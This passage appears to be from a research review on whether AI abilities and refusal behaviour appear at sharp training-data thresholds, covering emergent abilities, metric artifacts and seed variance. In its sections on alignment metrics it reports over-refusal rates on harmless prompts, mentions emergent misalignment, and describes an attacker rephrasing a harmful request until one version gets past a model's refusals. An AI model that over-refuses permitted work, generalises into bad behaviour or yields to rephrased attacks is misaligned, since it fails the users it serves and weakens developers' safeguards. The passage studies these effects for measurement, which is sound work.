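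Lu, Letey and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a transition of this kind for a simplified transformer. According to *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025), the transition occurs when the number of tasks equals the number of weights per task, and it still occurs when the training tasks have more structure. For eight weights that would be eight tasks, about 2,000 times fewer than the base model needed. Much of the gap is probably because the simplified model can't represent the recall predictor exactly. A model that is bad at recall needs less task variety before it adopts the general method.

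### Whether the general method lasts

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the choice between recall and the general method as a trade between fit and complexity. Recall fits the training tasks better, but it is more complex because it has to store them all. Varma and colleagues' efficiency argument about grokking is similar, with the size of the weights as the cost. Wurgaft and colleagues express the balance as

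score for recall = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is recall's advantage in fit, ΔK is its extra complexity, and γ and α are constants fitted to the experiments. A third fitted constant adjusts how heavily complexity counts. The model's output is a weighted average of the two predictors. A positive score puts more weight on recall, and a negative score puts more on the general method.

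Early in training, N is small and complexity outweighs fit, so the model uses the general method. As N grows, fit eventually outweighs complexity, and the model switches to recall. Suppose γ is 1, α is 0.5, ΔL is 0.1 and ΔK is 10. The two sides balance when √N = 100, after 10,000 steps. Suppose also that doubling the number of tasks doubles ΔK to 20 and halves ΔL to 0.05, since the two predictors give more similar answers when there are more tasks. The two sides then balance when √N = 400, after 160,000 steps. A researcher who stops every run at 100,000 steps will see recall in the first case and the general method in the second, and will report a threshold between them.

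Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task, and on guessing the mix of colored balls in an urn. With three fitted constants, it closely tracked the transformers' predictions across many combinations of task count and training time, and in regression it explained 97% of the variation on average. Wider networks needed a smaller complexity penalty, which agrees with the finding that capacity raises the threshold. The complexity measure is the weak point. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data for each predictor, and in three classification conditions they had to multiply one estimate by five to get a good fit.

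They also dispute the claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a model closer to ridge regression. In their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks, transformers moved closer to both ridge regression and recall over 100,000 steps, but approached recall faster. They expect these models to turn away from ridge regression eventually, but did not train them long enough to see this. Until a model does turn away, its predictions on new tasks keep getting closer to the best possible ones, and that matters more to a developer than which predictor it is approaching faster.

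Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, did observe the turn. They used a version of the urn task in which each document consists of random words from one of D topics, and a topic is a set of probabilities over K words. A model can learn the topics and recognize which one a document comes from. Alternatively, it can use a counting method that works on any topic, giving each word a probability proportional to its count so far plus one. With a vocabulary of 32, a word that appeared 3 times in the first 10 gets a probability of 4/42, or about 10%.

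The theory gives each method its own critical amount of data. For the counting method, this amount depends on the vocabulary and document length but not on the number of topics. Recall takes over once the number of training words exceeds D × K, the number of probabilities to store. With 512 topics and a vocabulary of 32 words, that is 16,384 training words, or 128 documents of 128 words each. One-layer transformers matched both predictions. As the training set grew, their error on new topics first fell and then rose steeply.

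With enough topics, there is therefore a range of training set sizes in which the general method prevails. Doubling the number of topics doubles the upper limit of that range, while adding documents on the same topics eventually takes the model past it. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the model inevitably loses the general method as the training set grows, unless something limits the model's size or training. Stopping each run when its error on new topics was lowest avoided the later rise in that error. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) describes a similar contrast over training time in a simplified network. Test error rose during training with 10 training tasks but kept falling with 100.

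The longest runs by Raventós and colleagues used about a billion prompts and showed no such turn above the threshold. The runs may have been too short, or the networks may have been too small to store that many tasks. Either way, the number of tasks a model needs depends on how much data it sees for each one, so 2^14 is not a constant.

### Similar tasks count for less

The number of tasks doesn't measure how much they differ. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, varied both. Each task was again a list of weights, this time ten, which they treated as a direction in ten-dimensional space. They drew the training tasks from a cap around one fixed direction, like the area around a pole on a globe. A cap of 15 degrees contains only very similar tasks, and one of 180 degrees covers the whole sphere.

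They trained 480 models: 12 cap sizes, 10 task counts from 4 to 2,048, and four runs of each combination. With an error of 0.01 as the cut-off between good and poor performance, the models fell into three groups:

- With too few tasks, models did well only on the tasks they had trained on.
- With many tasks from a narrow cap, they also handled new tasks inside the cap, but failed outside it.
- With many tasks from a wide cap, they handled tasks in every direction, including the opposite pole.

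In a separate set of runs with a new task for every prompt, models changed from the second kind of behavior to the third at about 120 degrees. That angle stayed the same when the researchers changed the number of dimensions or layers. Adding noise moved it to about 135 degrees, and in one nonlinear version of the task it was about 60. Models trained on caps of 45 degrees or more already generalized somewhat beyond them, so the change was not all-or-nothing.

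In ten dimensions, a 120-degree cap contains about 94% of all directions, so these models had to generalize to only the remaining 6%. In three dimensions, the same cap contains 75%. The threshold stayed near 120 degrees in both cases, so it seems to depend on how far the tasks spread rather than on what share of all possible tasks they cover.

In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on generalization for a simplified transformer. The model can handle new combinations of the directions in its training tasks but not directions that are missing from all of them. For example, if some training tasks use only the first and second weights and others use only the second and third, the model can learn tasks that use all three, but it will fail on tasks that depend on a fourth weight. This limit can't by itself explain the 120-degree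 threshold, because even a narrow cap contains directions that together span the whole space.

Kwon and colleagues also found that variety speeds up learning. A transformer trained on a mixture of three kinds of task got past its initial plateau sooner than one trained on any single kind. Some apparent variety thresholds may therefore partly reflect how long the models were trained.

### Following new instructions

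The sharpest variety threshold comes from a task closer to how developers train chatbots. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a model on instructions paired with good responses and hope it will follow other instructions too. Zhang, Wang and Charton built a minimal version of this in *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), where each instruction is a rule for rewriting a string of letters. For example, the rule "iss → art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small transformers from scratch on one million examples, varied the number of distinct rules, and tested the models on 100,000 examples with new rules.

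Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never generalized, even with thousands of examples of each. Models trained on 1,000 or more always did, even with only a handful of examples per rule. Generalization appeared sharply at around 400 rules, although elsewhere in the paper the researchers put the minimum at 500. If "never" means below 10% and "always" means above 90%, the transition width is at most 3.3 (1,000/300).

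Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on the new rules. They don't define accuracy further, but it most likely means that the whole output string had to be right. Such an all-or-nothing metric could account for some of the threshold's sharpness. The experiment also fixed the total at a million examples, so more rules always meant fewer examples of each. It therefore doesn't show whether the threshold would stay at 400 with a hundred thousand examples or a hundred million.

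In a harder version, 10% to 50% of the examples contained nothing to replace, and the right response was to copy the string unchanged. Models trained on too few rules copied every string, so they scored well only on the examples that needed no change, much like a model that refuses everything. Models trained on more than about 400 rules learned to tell the two cases apart.

Variety in the strings mattered as well as variety in the rules. In one experiment, the researchers controlled how many times the letters to be replaced appeared in each training string, then tested on strings with anywhere from 1 to 20 appearances. Accuracy on new rules was:

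| Appearances in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 0% | 59% | 84% |
| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| a mix of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

With mixed strings, 500 rules were enough for 62% accuracy, but they were nearly useless with any single type of string, where even 2,000 rules did not reach 90%. The required number of rules therefore depends on what else varies in the data and on how broad the test is.

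Similar rules were less useful here too. When every training rule followed one strict pattern, such as repeated letters, models never generalized to looser rules. Models trained on a mixture of three strict patterns did generalize, but 500 rules were too few and 5,000 were needed for high accuracy. When a few rules supplied most of the examples, accuracy dropped steeply with 1,000 rules but held up with 10,000.

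### Outside synthetic tasks

These experiments mostly used small networks trained from scratch. For pretrained models, there is good evidence that variety helps but much less evidence of a threshold.

In *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024), Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the replacement. With few distinct instructions, the model learned only to leave a sentence unchanged when there was nothing to replace. It performed better with more instructions. In a later version of the paper, *Only-IF* (2024), they fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 50,000 examples of applying algebra rules. Accuracy on unseen rules rose with the number of rules in the data. They give no threshold for either model, and both tasks are synthetic.

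*Only-IF* also reports gains from variety in real instruction data. Coding models followed instructions better when their training data included subjects other than code, and general-purpose models improved with a more varied mixture even when the amount of data stayed the same. These gains are as consistent with gradual improvement as with a threshold.

More recent work on AI agents suggests gradual improvement. Developers now train agents in many artificial environments using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a project that built more than 45,000 software environments and found log-linear gains on a test of fixing real software bugs: each doubling of the number of environments added about the same amount. The survey adds that these gains level off quickly if the environments are too alike. *A Deep Dive into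 Scaling RL for Code Generation* (2026) compared training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four kinds of environment with training on 25,000 real coding problems. A Llama model with 8 billion weights did better on unfamiliar math tests after training on the synthetic problems, which were fewer but more varied.

A log-linear curve has no threshold, but it is an average over many problems, so separate thresholds for individual skills could add up to a smooth rise, as with partial rules for refusal.

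Applying these results to alignment data also requires deciding what counts as a task. Raventós and colleagues point out that nobody has a clear way to divide a body of text into tasks. A set of 2,000 refusals could be one task (refusing), 30 tasks (one for each type of harm), or several hundred (one for each type of harm in each language of the instruction-tuning data). The first two counts are far below the 400 rules that string rewriting required, and the third may be above 400. Even a correct count would not measure how similar the requests are.

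## The view that the metric creates the threshold

String rewriting showed the sharpest threshold in task diversity, and an all-or-nothing score probably contributed to it. Some researchers go further and argue that the metric alone can produce a jump. Their argument comes from a dispute about model size, but it applies equally to the amount of training data.

### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, including three-digit addition, until they reached 13 billion weights, and Google's LaMDA models did until they reached 68 billion.

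Another of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion weights and no major design change.

Wei and colleagues plotted performance against training compute and model size, so these are not data thresholds as defined here. All the GPT-3 models had the same amount of training text (300 billion tokens), as did all the PaLM models (780 billion), so jumps within those families can't come from more data. The largest Chinchilla model had about four times as much text as the smallest, so jumps in that family could come from more data or from larger models and more compute. Wei and colleagues also cite one result that is closer to a data threshold.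 In earlier work on grammar, with model size and compute held constant, models learned a rule once its examples passed a certain frequency in the training data.

### How exact match hides progress

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), start from the observation that a model's average error per token usually falls smoothly as the model grows. Its chance p of getting a single token right therefore rises smoothly too. But exact match counts an answer of L tokens as right only if every token is right. If mistakes on different tokens are independent, the chance of that is

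exact match = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Exact match | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

The first three steps in the table remove three of the five wrong tokens, but exact match rises only to 11%. Removing most of the other two raises it to 90%. A researcher who looks only at exact match sees a long flat stretch and then a steep climb, even though the number of wrong tokens falls steadily throughout.

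Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes are not really independent. If a model that gets one digit wrong tends to get the others wrong too, exact-match accuracy will be closer to the per-digit accuracy p, and the effect will be weaker.

How much of a data threshold could this explain? Suppose accuracy per token follows the Hill formula with k = 1, which is a very gradual curve, and reaches 50% at 1,000 training examples. Exact match then behaves as follows:

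| Tokens in the answer | Examples for 10% | Examples for 50% | Examples for 90% | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 81 |
| 5 | 1,710 | 6,725 | 46,960 | 27 |
| 10 | 3,860 | 13,930 | 94,410 | 24 |
| 100 | 42,930 | 143,770 | 948,600 | 22 |

Exact match mostly moves the threshold. With ten-token answers, the model needs about 14 times as much data to reach 50%, while the transition width shrinks from 81 to 24. Longer answers raise the threshold further but hardly narrow the transition any more. A very sharp threshold under exact match therefore requires per-token accuracy to rise fairly steeply with data. On the same assumptions, if the string-rewriting answers were ten tokens long, their transition width, which is at most 3.3 under exact match, would be at most about 5 when scored token by token.

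In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) derive a similar delay for model scale. If the error rate on each part of an answer falls in proportion to 1/scale^α, an answer with k parts reaches a high pass mark at about k^(1/α) times the scale that a single part needs. They also tested a panel of recent language models on questions with multi-part answers. Exact match stayed near zero until one model passed, while a graded score rose smoothly across the panel.

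Scores on multiple-choice tests can jump even though the answers are short. A model usually gets full marks on a question if it assigns the right option the highest probability, and nothing otherwise. With two options, raising the probability of the right one from 49% to 51% takes the score from zero to full marks. The Brier score, here the squared difference between that probability and 1, barely changes (0.26 to 0.24). The score on a whole test jumps only if many questions cross 50% at about the same model size. If the crossings are spread out, the average rises gradually.

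### When a small test reads zero

Small tests make the flat stretch look flatter. A model that gets half its tokens right produces about one perfect ten-token answer in 1,000. On a 100-question test, it has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of getting every question wrong, so the researcher will probably record a score of zero and conclude that the ability is absent. The chance of a zero is still 37% with 1,000 questions, and getting it down to 5% takes about 3,000.

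Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution. A test of 100 questions can give a score of 0% or 1% but nothing in between, so it can't distinguish a model that never succeeds from one that has begun to. The problem is much worse for exact match than for a count of wrong tokens, which would already have fallen from ten to five. Researchers who want to keep an all-or-nothing metric can use a larger test instead, but it may need to be very large.

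### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first rescored GPT-3's arithmetic. They asked four versions of the model, with 350 million to 175 billion weights, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they scored by exact match, performance jumped with model size if the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved steadily. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer roughly as p^L predicts.

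This is good evidence that partial progress came before the jump, but weaker evidence that the progress was smooth, since the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26. Either metric could have a step that four points so far apart would not show.

The second test covered BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. To find possible jumps, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the total rise in a model family's score by the typical step from one size to the next. A family that scores 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and then 50% gets a value of 50, while one that climbs from 0% to 50% in four equal steps gets 4. At most 5 of the 39 metrics showed any emergent abilities by this measure. In a separate list that Wei labeled by hand, over 92% of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

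That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks used each metric. If most BIG-Bench tasks used those two, most emergent abilities would appear under them even if the metric made no difference. In a more direct check, the researchers used the Brier score to rescore the LaMDA models on tasks where their multiple-choice accuracy had jumped, and the jumps disappeared. Chance may also have produced some of the reported cases. By the researchers' count, BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, so a jump could appear in up to 88,000 combinations.

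For the third test, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence:

- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose abruptly.
- They trained transformers to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose gradually, but it appeared to jump when a model had to classify several in a row correctly to score at all.
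- A similar rule, with sets of up to ten handwritten digits, produced a jump in a third type of network.

The image experiments show that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but they can't show that this is what happened in language models. The relevant evidence on that question is the rescored arithmetic and LaMDA results.

Schaeffer's public claims went further than the paper. In *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer said of human-level AI that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The paper concludes only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and it explicitly leaves open that language models have real ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports jumps that persist under continuous metrics. The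 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metric choice explains some cases but not all.

The argument also applies to jumps over training time. In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) produced grokking in simple linear networks and found that the late rise in accuracy can be an artifact of the accuracy measure. This probably doesn't fully explain grokking in modular addition, where Bi and colleagues found a transition in the network's internal activity.

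A continuous metric doesn't always reveal hidden progress. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes networks learning parity, or whether certain inputs contain an odd number of ones. Both the error rate and the continuous loss fell abruptly, and only the weights on the relevant inputs changed gradually.

### Whether partial credit matters

Wei and colleagues had already raised the problem with exact match in 2022. On six tasks where small models scored near chance, they found that the models' loss was still improving. The two sides therefore agree that there is often hidden progress but disagree about how important it is.

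Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often the score people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. On this view, a model that goes from 0% to 60% on exact match has gained a useful ability, regardless of how its accuracy on individual digits changed.

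The reply is right about usefulness, but whether people could have predicted the ability is a separate question. Schaeffer and colleagues treat the choice of metric as dependent on its purpose, and suggest that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. A developer who cares only about fully correct answers can still use the number of wrong digits in small models' answers as an early warning. Wei accepted that a smooth metric would be very significant if people could use it to predict the all-or-nothing one, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

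The p^L formula suggests one reason why prediction is hard even when the underlying curve is smooth. Suppose a developer forecasts that a larger model will get 99% of tokens right, and the true figure is 98%. The forecast is off by only one percentage point, but for a 100-token answer, the developer would have expected 37% exact match and the model would get 13%.

The developer also has to know what to measure. Arithmetic divides easily into digits, but Windows on Theory points out that people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li says that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when, and that in this sense the abilities remain unpredictable.

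### Cutoffs in alignment metrics

Refusal rates can also jump because they turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. In *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?*, published in Communications of the ACM, Schaeffer compares this to basketball players who pass a test only if they make 90% of their shots. A group that averages 88% could have a pass rate of 1%, and a little more practice could then raise that rate greatly.

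*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a model of this kind for factual questions. Each question has an underlying refusal score, the scores follow a bell curve, and the refusal rate is the share of questions above a cutoff. The same model can describe harmful requests. Suppose that each doubling of the alignment data raises the average score by one point, and that the cutoff is zero. The table compares a varied set of test requests, whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, with a set of very similar requests, whose standard deviation is 0.25:

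| Training examples | Average refusal score | Refusal rate, varied requests | Refusal rate, similar requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | −2 | 2% | 0% |
| 500 | −1 | 16% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 4,000 | 2 | 98% | 100% |

The average score rises by the same amount at every step in both cases. Going from 10% to 90% refusal takes a rise of 2.56 standard deviations, so

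width = 2^(2.56 × s / g)

where s is the standard deviation and g is the gain from each doubling of the data. The width is 5.9 for the varied requests and 1.6 for the similar ones. A test set full of near-duplicates can therefore make a gradual change in the model look like a sharp data threshold.

Such a cutoff can enter in several places. If a researcher has the model always choose its most probable next token, a small change in probability can turn the start of an answer into the start of a refusal. Sampling many responses to each request avoids this, because the share of refusals then tracks the probability. The method for detecting refusals may add another cutoff. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if the similarity between its opening and a stock refusal exceeds 0.6. If more training data gradually raised that similarity from 0.5 to 0.7 on every request,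 the measured refusal rate would go from 0% to 100%. Researchers studying emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad bad behavior, also commonly apply a cutoff to a judge's scores.

The problem of resolution arises again when harmful behavior is rare. A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests has a 37% chance of passing a 100-request test without a failure. *Dialectics of Alignment* tested over-refusal on 913 harmless prompts and found rates of 1.33% and 1.86% for two models, a difference of five prompts.

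In some cases, Wei's point about usefulness is stronger for safety than for arithmetic. An attacker who can rephrase a harmful request ten times needs only one version to work. If a model refuses each version 95% of the time, and the attempts are independent, it refuses all ten only 60% of the time. The developer has good reason to care about the chance of refusing all ten, but the refusal rate per attempt will show progress much earlier.

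A researcher can check how much a threshold depends on the cutoff by saving the underlying scores and trying different cutoffs. In the example with varied requests, raising the cutoff by one point would move the threshold from 1,000 examples to 2,000. If the threshold stays at the same dataset size over a wide range of cutoffs, the underlying scores must jump at that size.

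## The view that thresholds are shifting odds across training runs

Even when the underlying scores jump, the jump may be specific to one training run. *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) argues that for some skills, each run either learns the skill or doesn't, depending partly on the random seed, and that a larger model or more data gradually raises the share of runs that learn it. Researchers who train one model per size see a jump at the size where their runs happen to change from failing to succeeding, and with other seeds they might have seen it at a different size.

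### Two groups of runs

If a researcher trains 100 copies of a model with different seeds, the scores usually gather around one value. For the skills that Zhao and colleagues studied, they often form two groups, one of failures and one of successes, with few runs in between. Statisticians call such a distribution bimodal. (The mode is the most common score, and a bimodal distribution has two peaks.)

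In an invented example, failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 95%:

| Training examples | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The mean score rises steadily, but the most common score jumps from 5% to 95% between 1,000 and 2,000 examples, even though the success rate rises by only 20 percentage points over that range.

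If a researcher trains only once at each dataset size, the shape of the curve depends partly on luck. If the runs are independent, there is a 68% chance of a single clean jump. The chance of a clean jump between 1,000 and 2,000 examples is 29%, and the chances of one a step earlier or a step later are 19% each. There is also a 28% chance that the score drops somewhere as the data grow, which many researchers would blame on a bug. The success rate has a transition width of 8 (4,000/500), but a clean jump on this grid would suggest a width below 2.

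### The addition experiment

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Labels marked each digit's place, and the networks output the answer's digits in reverse, so for 34 + 28 they output 2, then 6. They trained 200 networks at each size, varying the number of layers and the width separately.

At many sizes, the exact-match scores split into a high group and a low group. The most common score rose sharply at one point, while the mean, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy, and the average score among those runs all rose more smoothly.

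The smallest networks were an exception, since successful runs appeared suddenly once networks had three layers, or two attention heads (the parts of a transformer that select which other tokens to use). Zhao and colleagues call this the minimum capacity for the task. It is well below the size at which most runs succeed, so a researcher who trains one network per size will probably overestimate this minimum.

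Like the view that the learner changes its solution, this position treats success as a real difference between networks. It also allows for a real lower limit. As in the metric view, the visible jump comes from how people measure, but the cause is the number of runs instead of the score.

Scoring by exact match on a 40-digit answer could itself split the runs into two groups, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous metric, the network's error on the worst token of each answer. An average over all the tokens would have hidden a single wrong digit. The runs still fell into two groups on this metric.

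The odds of success don't always improve with network size. In a second task, networks were trained to count from one number to another over sequences of up to 30 numbers, then tested on sequences of 60. As Zhao and colleagues widened the networks, the share of successful runs first fell and then rose, although the successful runs kept getting better. Someone looking only at the mean would have concluded that moderately wider networks are worse at counting.

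### Varying the share of multiple-choice data

Zhao and colleagues also tested pretrained models, this time varying the data. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then continued pretraining on different mixtures of news text and multiple-choice exam questions, with 80 random reinitializations for each.

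When exam questions made up 5% of the training data, almost all runs failed on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. At 10%, the runs split into two groups. Above 20%, every run reached at least chance level, which is 25% with four options. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B needed a smaller share, though it was also trained for five passes over the data instead of two.

The runs again fell into separate groups on a continuous metric, including groups among the low-scoring runs at 5% that accuracy had lumped together. But the distribution of training loss across seeds had a single smooth peak, so the split doesn't seem to be ordinary training noise.

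Of these experiments, this one is the closest to alignment training because it trains a model that already has broad knowledge on a small amount of specialized data. But the random top layers substitute for full training runs with different seeds, which would have required far more compute. Developers normally fine-tune from one fixed set of weights, so their runs may vary less. The test also requires both knowledge of the material and answers in the right format, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the sudden improvement to the format. A model that scores below chance may have learned many of the answers but not reply with a letter.

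The word "gradual" needs some care here too. The odds went from almost no successes to no failures as the share of exam questions rose about fourfold. (Whether the share or the number of questions matters is a separate issue.)

The 2026 revision, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, reports an even faster change in a grammar experiment. Small transformers learned to turn statements into questions. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the right rule moves "does" to the front, while a shortcut moves the first auxiliary verb, "doesn't". Every question in the training data fitted both rules. The networks just had to copy the other sentences, and only some of those had a structure that favored the right rule.

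When 10% of those sentences had that structure, mean accuracy on sentences that tell the rules apart jumped from near zero to about 80%. Individual runs scored either about 0% or between 80% and 100%. Even when all the sentences had the helpful structure, some of the 80 runs still used the shortcut. In this case the odds themselves seem to have a threshold, and over a wide range above it success is likely but not certain.

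### How sharply the odds change with data

If each training run has some probability of success, the critical dataset size can be defined as the number of examples at which half the runs succeed. *Replica Fragmentation and Glassy Dynamics in Parity Learning* (Han Ma, 2026) measured this size on a task where a network must output, at each position in a string of zeros and ones, whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A run counted as successful if, at some point in 120 passes through its data, it got every position right on at least 80% of unseen strings.

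Ma fitted the share of successful runs with a curve equivalent to the Hill formula, so the transition widths follow directly:

| Network | Positions in the string | Examples for half the runs to succeed | Transition width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 12 | 349 | 1.5 |
| Transformer | 12 | 1,111 | 3.1 |
| Transformer | 16 | about 2,600 | 2.9 |
| Transformer | 20 | about 9,300 | 12 |

The odds therefore have their own threshold, which can be quite sharp or very broad depending on the network and the task. Some of the sharpness comes from requiring every position to be right. Each run also drew its own training examples, so the odds reflect chance in both the data and the seed.

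Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, found a similar pattern in modular arithmetic, using a transformer with only 11,856 weights. On one task, none of five runs generalized from 10% of the possible examples, three of five did from 20%, and all five did from 40%. Individual runs rarely ended up partially generalized. On a related task, none of three runs generalized from 20%, but when Ootani trained ten, three did.

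Even with the same random seed, changing the number of processor threads flipped the result of 49 out of 300 runs. The thread count affects only how the computer rounds its sums, and changing it did not detectably change the overall success rate.

### Late successes and lost skills

The odds also depend on when the researcher stops training. In a separate experiment, Ma trained 16 transformers on the same 1,280 strings for 600 passes. All 16 reached the 80% mark, the earliest after 65 passes and the latest after 337. With a limit of 120 passes, the slower ones would have counted as failures. Every run also later fell below 50% and then recovered, so a run counted as "learned" or "not learned" may not stay that way. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), an earlier study of the same grammar task, also found runs that kept switching between the two rules without settling on one.

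*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a reason why the timing varies. The study used Pythia, a family of public language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten did at each size from 160 million weights up. The timing varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned earlier on average.

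Within a run, the probability of the right answer jumped between one checkpoint and the next. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, they recovered most of the improvement. They suggest that training searches for a useful pattern in each head, so a model with more heads has a better chance of developing one early. More training data could also improve the chance if it means more training steps. The evidence covers simple skills in models with fewer than a billion weights, and most tests used a single prompt.

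### Alignment studies with one model per dataset size

Researchers who train only one model per dataset size in an alignment study can't tell a threshold from a lucky run. In the invented example, a single run on 1,000 examples fails 60% of the time, and a researcher who sees it fail might conclude that 1,000 examples are too few. The chance that every run fails drops to 22% with three runs and 8% with five.

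Ellen Ma and Anand (2026) ran into this problem in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* when they fine-tuned a modern pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on up to 250 examples of short programs that combine two operations. The curve from one seed had a plateau and then a jump, but the average of three seeds rose smoothly, from 0% to 34% of unseen problems solved within 64 attempts. Two of the 24 runs failed, both at small dataset sizes. These results support the warning about single runs more than the idea that runs fall into two groups, since most runs succeeded to some degree and the successful ones improved with more data.

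For safety behavior, there is good evidence that seeds matter but none here of two groups:

- *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model fine-tuned on the same general instructions ended with a harmfulness score of either 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.
- *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three ways of training Qwen3-8B to refuse. The rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by at most 2.3 percentage points between seeds, and over-refusal by up to 8. The largest effects of changing the training data were much bigger than either.

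Two seeds are too few to reveal two groups of runs, because even if both groups were equally likely, both runs would land in the same group half the time. The usual error bars don't help, since they cover only the variation from the choice of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, in fine-tuning for a low-resource language, the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions.

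If alignment data behave this way, extra runs may cost less than extra data. In the invented example, three runs on 1,000 examples have a 78% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 90% for one run on 4,000. But the developer still has to identify the successful run, which can be difficult. In the grammar experiments, networks that had learned the shortcut did as well on familiar kinds of sentence as those that had learned the right rule. Similarly, if a developer tests refusals only on requests like those in the training data, a model that has generalized and one that hasn't could get identical scores.

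Measuring the odds takes many more runs. Ootani puts the uncertainty of a success rate from ten seeds at roughly 15 to 30 percentage points either way, so ten seeds can separate 10% from 90% but not 40% from 60%. The training examples need to vary as well. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), the number of runs that grokked rose from 0 to 11 to 16 out of 16 across three training fractions, but each fraction used only one random selection of examples. The difference could therefore come from the amount of data or from the particular examples selected. A study of refusals could avoid this problem by drawing several samples at each dataset size, and it could save money by training most of its extra runs at the sizes where the first few runs give different results.

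## The view that alignment needs only a few examples

On this view, a model learns how to behave well during pretraining, and the alignment data only have to select that behavior. Pretraining data contain many refusals and many harmful answers, so a base model could continue a harmful request with either. A handful of examples might be enough to make refusal the default. The critical dataset size would then be very small. Further examples would add little, and the developer might not need to train with extra seeds either.

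### The superficial alignment hypothesis

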